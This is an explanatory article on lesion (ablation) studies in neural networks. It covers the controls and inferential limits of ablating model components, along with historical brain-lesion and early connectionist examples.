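# Lesion studies in neural networks: testing whether a component does what is claimed of it

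## What a lesion experiment on a network tries to show

In a lesion study of a neural network, researchers disable one part of a trained network and measure what the network can no longer do. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer that a brain region is involved in an ability when damage to the region accompanies loss of the ability. Researchers who work on artificial networks usually call a lesion an "ablation". Most of their experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

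Networks are easier to lesion than brains. A researcher can read every number inside a network, remove a part exactly, and run the same input again with the part back in place. The hard step is inferring what the part does from what the network loses without it. A part can be necessary for a task without performing it, just as a radio needs its power cord to play even though the cord does not decode the signal.

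### The parts that researchers remove

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activation, with one number for each unit, or neuron. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how strongly one unit influences another. The simplest lesion sets a single unit to zero for every input. Larger lesions set a whole layer or a block of weights to zero.

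Modern language models are transformers, a design with more varied parts. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. A standard layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

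h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the vector for the input token, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the heads and the MLP in layer k. Because the stream is the sum of these terms, lesioning a head deletes one of them. It also changes the outputs of every later head and MLP, since they are computed from the stream, and the measured deficit includes the effects of those changes.

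Single units often make poor targets, because one unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) therefore define a feature, an interpretable property that the network encodes, as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed vector φ of length one, and the dot product φ·h measures how much of it the activation h contains. Researchers lesion the direction by subtracting that amount, which changes h to h − (φ·h)φ. A few directions span a subspace, the set of all their linear combinations, whose rank is the number of independent directions. A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them. Any of these targets can be called a component.

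### From a claim to a comparison

A lesion experiment tests a claim that a component performs a particular function, for instance that five attention heads carry out a model's arithmetic. If the claim is true, the model should fail at arithmetic without those heads but still do well at tasks that need none. The researchers lesion the heads and measure the model's performance. They compare the result with the intact model and, if they are careful, with a matched control, a lesion of the same size, position or strength applied to parts without the claimed function.

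An ablation can fail to remove the intended component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two pieces of code for ablating single heads, a naive one from an existing implementation and a correct one. Both were meant to ablate the same heads, but they acted at different points in the attention block. On a copying task, the head effects measured with the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

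A lesion experiment also needs a measure that can fall. In the same experiments, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, solved none of 200 arithmetic problems before any lesion. Accuracy cannot drop below zero, so by that measure every head would look irrelevant to arithmetic. The log-probability the model assigned to the correct answer is a finer measure, and it averaged −7.44, so it could still rise or fall.

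### What a deficit can establish

The claim that a component performs a function is easy to confuse with three weaker claims: that the component is necessary for the function, that it is sufficient for the function, and that it carries information about the function.

A lesion bears most directly on necessity. Barez and colleagues score it as the share of performance that disappears with C:

necessity = 1 − (performance without C) / (performance of the intact model)

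The score applies only to the prompts used to compute it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence of necessity "on a distribution", since another feature might compensate on other inputs. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more strictly that an average drop over many prompts does not show that C was necessary for any particular answer. That would be a counterfactual claim about one input, and it requires a model of what stays fixed when C is removed. The objection is weaker for networks than for patients, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt without C, but the researcher must still decide what to hold fixed.

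To test sufficiency, researchers do the reverse and ablate everything except C to see whether F survives. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) describes such a test on a network trained on protein sequences, with every component outside the supposed circuit set to zero. The test is sensitive to the choice of substitute values because most of the network now runs on them. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the necessity measurement hardly changed across three choices of substitute while the sufficiency measurement changed severalfold, so the paper claims only necessity. Neither property implies the other. A component can be sufficient but unnecessary if a second route exists, or necessary but insufficient, like the power cord of a music player.

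Researchers can show without a lesion that C carries information about F by training a probe, a small classifier, to read a label such as whether a prompt asks for addition or subtraction off C's activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that a successful probe does not guarantee that the activation plays any causal role in what the network does. A lesion can supply some of the missing evidence by testing whether behaviour changes once the information the probe read is gone.

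A lesion alone cannot settle whether C itself performs the computation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model, and ablated the five heads that mattered most for adding and subtracting clock times. This lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Probes on the selected heads could identify the kind of task in a prompt. Restoring the leading head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Together, these results would normally be taken as proof that the head handles time arithmetic.

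Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. If the activation held the instruction to add, the model should have switched to adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control activation that involved no change of computation raised it by 1.338. The head was passing on the general context of the prompt, which the model needed for the task, rather than a specific operation.

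The wording of papers often blurs these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They graded the claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording more than error.

Geiger and colleagues put the logic of a lesion in formal terms. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simple one: the simple model must correctly predict the results of a chosen set of interventions on the detailed one. For a lesion meant to erase a concept, the simple model needs only three variables. X is the input, Z is 1 if the researcher has erased the concept and 0 otherwise, and Y is the output, which depends on both:

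Y = the degraded answer, if Z = 1 and the input X involves the concept
Y = the intact network's answer, in all other cases

If a lesion removes the concept "dog" from a network that captions pictures, the three-variable model is an exact abstraction only if the lesioned network miscaptions pictures of dogs in the expected way and captions every other picture exactly as before. The definition of a successful lesion therefore includes specificity, the degree to which the lesion harms the claimed function more than others. Z records whether the concept is gone, but no variable stands for the concept itself or the values it can take, so this kind of lesion tests whether the network uses a concept, not how it uses it.

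### Other explanations of the same deficit

Even if the lesion works as intended and performance on F drops, several things other than the loss of F's mechanism could have caused the drop, and each needs its own control.

- The lesion may have damaged the network in general, which a random lesion of equal size helps to reveal.
- The replacement value, often zero, may have given later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, which researchers can check by substituting the component's average value or its value on another input.
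- C may support many functions, F among them, which tests of other skills with the same needs would expose.
- F may depend on having a channel of that width, whatever passes through it, which calls for a matched-capacity control such as a random projection (a fixed, untrained map to the same number of dimensions).
- The task may have a shortcut, so that the score never measured F, which a spurious-capability check can detect by looking for the same score with the supposed mechanism absent, untrained or scrambled.

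When a lesion is severe, general damage is hard to rule out as the explanation for its effects. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that ablating a core set of parameters made a model's activations worse at predicting brain recordings. The lesion also caused an extreme rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A random-ablation control made general damage alone a less plausible explanation but did not rule it out. As further controls, the paper proposes lesions of graded size and lesions of different parameters that do equal overall harm to language modelling.

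Removing a component can do more damage than removing random ones even if the component supports many tasks, not just the one being tested. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and compared each lesion with a random one that removed the same number and types of components. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the random set. But when the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. The circuits made of whole heads and blocks were therefore necessary, but largely for all the tasks rather than specifically for their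 own. A double dissociation, in which a second lesion produces the opposite pattern of losses, would be stronger evidence of separate functions.

### A worked example

To test a claim that five attention heads perform arithmetic, researchers could measure the model's arithmetic and reading comprehension with all its heads intact, with those five removed, and with five random heads removed.

| | Arithmetic | Reading |
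|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 88 |
| Target lesion | 60 | 84 |
| Random lesion of equal size | 80 | 79 |

Arithmetic falls by 30 points under the target lesion, but some of that may be harm that the lesion does to any task. Reading gives an estimate of this harm, 4 points, and subtracting it leaves 30 − 4 = 26. Arithmetic might also be the more fragile skill, since one wrong step ruins a calculation, and then almost any lesion would hurt it more than reading. The random lesion measures this difference in fragility: 10 − 9 = 1. Subtracting it as well gives the specific effect:

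(30 − 4) − (10 − 9) = 25 points

Comparing the two lesions within each task first gives the same total and shows how much each task contributes. The target lesion lowers the arithmetic score by 20 points more than the random lesion does (30 − 10 = 20), and the reading score by 5 points less (4 − 9 = −5). So a fifth of the specific effect comes from the random lesion harming reading more than the target lesion did. That one random draw may have included a head needed for reading. Researchers should therefore repeat the random lesion many times and report the spread as well as the average.

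Other scores computed from the same table measure different things. The necessity score of Barez and colleagues is 1 − 60/90 = 0.33. Li and Subramani subtract the control lesion's effect first, which gives (80 − 60)/90 = 0.22. Barez and colleagues also define specificity as the effect on the target skill divided by the sum of the effects on all tested skills. It is 30/34 = 0.88 for the target lesion and 10/19 = 0.53 for the random one. This ratio doesn't reflect the size of the effects, so a lesion that lowered arithmetic by 3 points and reading by 0.4 would also score 0.88.

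Published results can be cleaner than the invented ones. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 percent and general ability by 1.0 percent. Ablating five random heads lowered performance on GSM8K by 6.0 percent on average (standard deviation 5.8) and on four general benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.8 percent. The same double subtraction gives a specific effect of roughly 35. Setting the selected heads to their average output instead of zero still lowered GSM8K performance by 36.3 percent, so most of the loss cannot be explained by zero being an unfamiliar value to the network.

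Recent papers use the double subtraction. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares the loss on a task that combines two simpler ones with the losses on the simple tasks. It then compares this selectivity with that of an equal-sized lesion outside the supposed mechanism. The result varies from task to task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) applies the double subtraction to edits of a fact inside the model. From the effect of an edit, it first subtracts the average effect of two control edits, then the adjusted effect of the same edit under an instruction that makes the fact irrelevant.

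### Lesioning a trained network and retraining without a part

Engineers also use "ablation" to mean justifying a new design by rebuilding the system without one module, training it afresh and showing that it does worse. *AblationBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can plan such studies, and its prompt allows them to remove, replace or add a part of a method. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the technical use of the word to Newell, who used it for the analytical purpose of removing components of a complex system to learn what each contributes.

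Removing a part before training and lesioning it afterward can give different results. DETR is a transformer that finds objects in photographs. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder turns the result into labelled boxes. When DETR's designers removed all the encoder blocks before training, average precision fell by 3.9 percentage points, while taking predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. From these and similar results, Hütten and colleagues expected encoder lesions to harm the trained network least. They then set random portions of the trained network's attention weights to zero, with 100 random draws for each lesion size. Zeroing half of the encoder's attention weights did more harm than any other lesion they tried, lowering box accuracy by 39 points and the classification score by 29. Zeroing half of the weights in the decoder's attention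 to the image lowered box accuracy by 26 points.

The losses are measured differently, so their sizes can't be compared, but the order of importance is reversed. This is probably because a network trained without an encoder can learn other ways to do the encoder's work, whereas the later layers of a finished network depend on the encoder they trained with. Retraining shows whether a design needs a part to learn the task, while a lesion shows whether one finished network relies on that part. General damage or unfamiliar values could still have caused the lesion's effect, because an encoder with half its attention weights set to zero still sends the decoder a signal, and a corrupted signal may do more harm than no signal.

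## Lesions in brains and early network models, 1861 to 2017

Neurologists and physiologists faced the problem of general damage long before artificial neural networks existed. To address it, they first developed several of the controls that researchers now use on networks.

### Patients and animals

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who for years had said almost nothing except the syllable "tan", though he seemed to understand other people. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and, after similar cases, inferred that the faculty of articulate speech was located there. He could not choose the location or size of a lesion, and a single case did not let him compare the effects of an equally large lesion elsewhere in the brain.

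In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed different amounts of cortex from different places, and tested how well the rats remembered or learned the mazes. He concluded that the amount removed often mattered more than the place. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* gives his two principles. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to carry out functions lost with other parts. Mass action means that performance of a complex function falls in proportion to the extent of the injury.

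Lashley did not think this held for every ability. He and Wiley wrote in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that some functions depended on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way, while others declined with the extent of the damage. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed Lashley's memory data and found that damage to the parietal cortex caused deficits that were largely independent of lesion size. The principles may therefore be weaker than Lashley believed, but the difficulty he raised remains. If two lesions differ in size, a difference in their effects is weak evidence that location matters. For this reason, researchers who lesion language models, some of them to imitate aphasia, now use random lesions of equal size for comparison.

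A rat may also do badly because of the anaesthetic or the opened skull. Experimenters therefore give some animals a sham operation, which includes every step except the removal of tissue. One later study of maze memory used both sham-operated rats and rats with a lesion at the frontal pole, which separated the effects of surgery from those of losing some other piece of cortex. The closest equivalent for a network is to run the lesioning code but write the component's own activation back in, which should leave the output unchanged. This catches code that accidentally disturbs the network, but not code that ablates the wrong place.

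Even with these controls, the harmed task may be the more fragile one. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking, although both depend on the knee. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that researchers need a second lesion with the opposite effect, and called the result a double dissociation. Medler et al. (2005) describe the classic example. Broca's patients understood speech fairly well but could not speak, while the German neurologist Carl Wernicke's patients, who had temporal lobe damage, could speak but understood little.

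The pair is stronger evidence than a single deficit. To see why, suppose tasks A and B both depend on the same resource, and that having less of it never improves either task. Let r₁ be the amount of the resource left after lesion 1 and r₂ the amount left after lesion 2.

- If A is worse after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, then r₁ < r₂.
- If B is worse after lesion 2 than after lesion 1, then r₂ < r₁.

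If one patient does worse than another on task A but better on task B, a single resource can't explain the pattern, however much the tasks differ in difficulty, because each patient would need to have less of the resource than the other. This argument compares the two patients on each task. Researchers often accept a weaker pattern, in which one patient is worse at A than at B and another is worse at B than at A. A single resource can produce that pattern. For example, mild damage might leave scores of 50 on A and 80 on B, and severe damage might leave scores of 40 and 20.

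Ruling out a single resource does not establish separate modules. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) states the usual conclusion cautiously, saying that the two brain areas are relatively independent in function. To infer modules, researchers must also assume, roughly, that damage to one part does not change how the others work, which Martha Farah called the locality assumption in 1994. Networks often violate this assumption because a lesion changes the input to every later part.

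### Damaged reading networks

Charles Wood tested such inferences in 1978 by lesioning a small neural model of associative memory that James Anderson and colleagues had published the year before. Some lesions gave results like Lashley's, and others seemed to show localisation, although the model worked in the same distributed way throughout.

Later researchers used damaged networks to imitate patients. In deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, a patient may read "river" aloud as "ocean" and also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for "scandal". Nearly all patients make both kinds of error, although one suggests trouble with meaning and the other trouble with letters. Hinton and Sejnowski found a first hint of an explanation in 1986. When they removed single intermediate units from a network that mapped 20 three-letter words to meanings, it gave wrong answers 1.4 percent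 of the time. Of those wrong answers, 59 percent were the exact meaning of another word, and that word was similar to the correct one more often than chance would predict.

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, describe the larger network that Hinton and Shallice lesioned in 1991. It mapped the spellings of 40 short words to their meanings through 28 letter units, 40 intermediate units and 68 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as "has legs". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units over several cycles, which moved a rough pattern toward the exact meaning of a word, a stable end point called an attractor.

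Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and repeated each lesion ten times. Lesions at all but one location produced both visual and semantic errors above chance. Damage near the letter units favoured visual errors and damage near the meaning units favoured semantic ones, but even damage confined to the clean-up system produced visual errors above chance. A visual error therefore does not prove that a visual stage is damaged, because words with similar spellings start the network in similar states and a distorted attractor can draw it to the wrong word.

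Some errors, such as "rat" for "cat", resemble the right word in both ways, and Hinton and Shallice had to work out how many to expect by chance. Of all pairs of words in their set, 36 percent shared a letter and 18 percent belonged to the same category. If visual and semantic errors arose independently, then V purely visual errors and S purely semantic ones would be accompanied by about this many mixed errors:

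M ≈ V × 0.18/0.82 + S × 0.36/0.64

With 100 errors of each pure kind, the formula predicts 22 + 56 = 78 mixed errors. The network made more mixed errors than predicted for all but one type of lesion. A large number of mixed errors would have meant little without this prediction for comparison.

In one of Hinton and Shallice's networks, lesions to the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units spared food words by an accident of training, although the result looked like evidence of a separate store for those words. After the lesions, the network still got 75 percent of food words right, against 34 percent in the next best category. The same lesions had no such effect in a second network that they had trained from different random starting weights.

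The way a researcher damages a network can also affect the result. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) compared severing connections, removing units, adding noise to weights or activations, and scaling all weights down. In a model of routine action sequences, every method except scaling had equivalent effects. In a model of word meaning, adding noise to the weights impaired naming more for animals than for artefacts, while severing connections impaired both. When they trained that model on an earlier set of items, severing connections impaired naming more for artefacts. They traced the differences to statistics of the training items, including how many features each kind had. A selective deficit can therefore reflect the training data as much as the organisation of the network.

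### Double dissociations without modules

In 1995 Plaut used a network of the same family to test the logic of double dissociation. Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "justice", but one patient, CAV, showed the reverse. By that logic, the two patterns suggest separate systems for the two kinds of word. Plaut's network had no such systems, yet damage to the connections from the letter units harmed mainly abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections harmed mainly concrete ones.

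*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this can happen. Concrete words had more features of meaning in the model than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, through which features support one another, and depended less on the input from the letters. Every word used both sets of connections, but each lesion did most harm to the words that depended most on the damaged set.

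Random damage was a second source of dissociations. Malharin and colleagues report that damage at either place in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They repeated the test in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually harmed performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. Damage to the recurrent connections harmed performance on concrete words more. Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results as double dissociations, but they compare the two kinds of word within each copy. This is the weaker pattern, and ordinary scatter around an average can produce it. Juola and Plunkett (2000) make the same point in *Why Double Dissociations Don't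 Mean Much* about their own single-mechanism network, whose apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. Researchers who study single patients are especially prone to this error because they are more likely to write up a striking patient than a typical one.

Defenders of double dissociation reply that some of these counterexamples depend on small networks, in which a single unit can have a large effect. Bullinaria and Chater argued in 1995 that damage to a fully distributed network produces dissociations in only one direction if the network is large enough that no unit matters much. On this view, Plaut's average result is not a counterexample, because the two sets of connections did partly different work. A researcher would have been right to infer some specialisation from the double dissociation, but wrong to infer a module for abstract words.

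Others deny that neuropsychologists ever relied on a special rule of inference, and treat a double dissociation as ordinary evidence to be weighed with other evidence. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater comes close to this position. He holds that double dissociation cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure as a general method, but that even a single dissociation can challenge a particular model. For example, some network models have difficulty accounting for patients who read real words well but fail on invented ones. Plaut's result also seems best read this way, as showing that a double dissociation excludes some explanations but leaves researchers to compare the others.

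### The Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody can check the conclusion of a brain lesion study against a full account of how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. A near-identical variant of the chip ran the Atari Video Game System. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring in a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

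Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours. They lesioned each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many. Each of the 186 transistors in the second row was necessary for exactly one game. By the logic of lesion studies, one might call some of them Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors, but Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading".

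The chip runs the Donkey Kong program by fetching its instructions one by one and carrying them out with general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that every game uses. No transistor contains anything about Donkey Kong. But suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong needs an addition that carries a 1 into a particular binary digit before its first frame. A transistor that passes on that carry would then be necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. Its function would still be to pass on a carry, and a fourth game that needed the carry would fail without it. The lesion result is correct for the three games tested, but the name "Donkey Kong transistor" misdescribes what the transistor does and wrongly implies that no other game would need it.

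A double dissociation would not have prevented the mistake. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, they form a perfect double dissociation, with no noise or differences between individuals. The two transistors do differ in function, but the difference has nothing to do with the games. Jonas and Kording suggest testing simpler behaviours, such as repeating one mathematical operation. Researchers could then connect a failure to an operation rather than to a whole game.

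Two details of the experiment limit what can be concluded from its counts. Jonas and Kording forced the transistors' inputs high, which left the transistors permanently on, rather than cutting them out. A transistor stuck on can corrupt signals that other circuits use, so forcing the transistors off might have given different counts. Also, a transistor that "had no effect" may still be needed after the first frame.

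Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. The same caution applies to trained networks, because engineers design a processor to run any program, whereas training fits a network's weights to particular tasks. A part devoted to one task is therefore more plausible in a network. The chip experiment shows only that finding a part necessary for just one task is not enough to establish that the part is devoted to that task.

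### Lesions in combination

In *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2021) followed up this result by asking how much of the problem came from lesioning one part at a time. The behaviour was again playing an arcade game, but they replaced the chip with a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had selected both its wiring and its weights, so no designer had built modules into it. The network received 12 numbers summarising two frames of the game and chose among six actions.

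The network played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a person. Before lesioning it, Fakhar and Hilgetag checked that it had learned anything. It scored 175 when they fed it noise instead of the game and 129 when they shuffled its weights, so its skill depended on both the game input and its particular weights.

They then lesioned every neuron and every connection one at a time, running 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had almost no effect, but removing only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

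The network was small enough for Fakhar and Hilgetag to find the reason in its activity. Neuron 0 stood for the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excited it, and the loop inhibited it. Without the loop, neuron 0 became too active and the player stood still. Removing the connection from −4 as well restored the score, because nothing then excited neuron 0. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in cats the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion reverses a deficit caused by the first.

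To measure such dependence, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned elements in many combinations and computed each element's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine starting with every element lesioned and restoring them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of element i is the average change in score at the moment when i returns:

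γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of elements, R runs over all n! orders, S is the set of elements restored before i in R, and v is the network's score with only those elements intact. A simplified case with invented scores illustrates the calculation for the loop and the input from −4.

| Intact connections | Score |
|---|---|
| Loop and input | 300 |
| Loop only | 300 |
| Input only | 100 |
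| Neither | 300 |

If the loop returns first, the score stays at 300. If it returns after the input, the score rises from 100 to 300. The loop's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0 and 200, which is 100. The input lowers the score by 200 if it returns first and changes nothing if it returns second, so its value is −100. Single lesions would have shown that the loop was important but would have shown no role for the input.

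In the real network, the loop had the highest Shapley value of any connection, and the input from −4 had a large negative value. Neuron 0, which had seemed irrelevant when lesioned alone, ranked first among the neurons. The input from −4 does no harm in the intact network because the loop cancels it, and removing it alone changed nothing. Its negative value comes from combinations in which the loop is already missing. A Shapley value thus describes an element's average role across many damaged networks, which may differ from its role in the intact one.

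Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the Shapley values showed no such relation to the changes. The agreement between the two single-lesion measures was weak support for the single-lesion ranking, because both came from the same one-at-a-time lesions and missed the same interaction.

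The method takes a lot of computation. With 51 connections there are 2⁵¹ possible combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders and tested about 70,000 distinct combinations of lesions on neurons and connections. They stress that a Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes. They used the scores to decide where to look, then identified the competition between "do nothing" and the other actions by following the activity of the neurons.

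Single lesions can also fail to reveal a part's contribution when other parts do the same job. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) gives the example of an orchestra, where removing one string player changes little because the others cover for the loss, but removing the whole section is a disaster. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a small network that classified handwritten digits, where ablating two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. The problem is worse in language models because later layers can partly make up for a lesion while the model processes the same prompt.

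## Deleting units and directions from trained networks, 2018 to 2022

By 2018, researchers had found many units in image-classifying networks that responded mainly to one kind of picture, such as cat faces or dog heads. Neuroscientists had long described brain cells in the same way, by recording what made each cell fire. Explaining a network's ability to recognise dogs by its dog unit, though natural, assumes that the network depends on that unit when it classifies images. Recordings show only that the unit responds to dogs, so researchers need another method, such as lesions, to test whether the network depends on it.

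### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran this test on three networks. One classified handwritten digits, one sorted small photographs into the ten classes of a dataset called CIFAR-10, and one classified the photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The two photograph networks were convolutional, meaning that they apply each learned filter at every position in the image. Morcos and colleagues treated all the outputs of one filter as a single unit. They averaged each unit's activity over the test images of each class and computed its class selectivity:

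selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 4/8 = 0.5. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

They then set the activity of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. They chose zero because fixing units at their average activity had done more harm. If selective units mattered most, the damage should have increased with selectivity. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when deleted. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so the selective units mattered less than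 the others. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Selective units were also no more important than unselective ones in the ImageNet network.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through their most selective units "may be misleading". They also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves performance on new images, made units less selective, which gave them another reason to suspect that selective units were not helpful. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, and left open whether units that respond to simpler features, such as curves or textures, would behave differently.

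The main result has held up. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that deleting the most selective units of a fully trained ImageNet network reduced overall accuracy less than deleting units in random order.

### Damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted this result but measured how deleting a unit changed accuracy on each class as well as overall. They deleted single units from networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

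One unit in a Places network responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, which would usually be taken as no effect, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

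Overall accuracy hides such losses because it is an average. Every class in the test set has the same number of images, so a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Suppose deleting unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 40 points and leaves the rest unchanged, while deleting unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points without A and by 0.5 points without B, so B looks more important, even though the largest loss in any single class is 40 points for A and 0.5 for B. A highly selective unit is likely to resemble A, so a measure that averages over classes will tend to make selective units look unimportant. Zhou and colleagues found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that deleting selective units reduced overall accuracy less than deleting other units did, but they also found that it reduced accuracy on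 the worst-affected class more.

The worst-class measure needs a baseline, because the worst of 365 changes will usually be a loss even if the lesion only adds noise. Zhou and colleagues got one by deleting random directions. They rotated a layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated them back, which removes a random mixture of units. Deleting single units caused larger worst-class losses than deleting these mixtures, so noise alone cannot explain the damage.

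They also deleted units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Five deletions lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. This comparison is less convincing, because the researchers had picked the first set of units for the damage their removal caused. A stronger test used several copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. A simple classifier, trained on three copies, used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class its deletion would harm most in two other copies. It was right for 38 percent of units, with 365 classes to choose from.

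A unit's selectivity is only a rough guide to the damage caused by deleting it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation of about 0.22 between selectivity and damage to the worst-affected class. It calls this relatively weak, since some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant. Measuring damage class by class is still useful. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), researchers studied an audio network and found that silencing 26 units that responded to both classical music and jazz harmed the classification of musical genres more than silencing random units did. In a second test, on emotion in speech, lesions of class-specific units had a clearer effect on their own classes than random lesions, whose effects were small and scattered across the classes.

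### Changing selectivity during training

Deleting a unit from a finished network leaves open whether the network needed selective units to learn its task, and it can miss a property that several units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how selective the units became in the first place. Training minimises a number called the loss, and they added a term to it:

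loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity of the units)

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no added term, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent.

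Any added term might interfere with learning the task, so comparing rewards and penalties of equal strength is more informative than looking at either alone. At a strength of 2, the networks trained with the penalty were about 6 percent more accurate than those trained with the reward.

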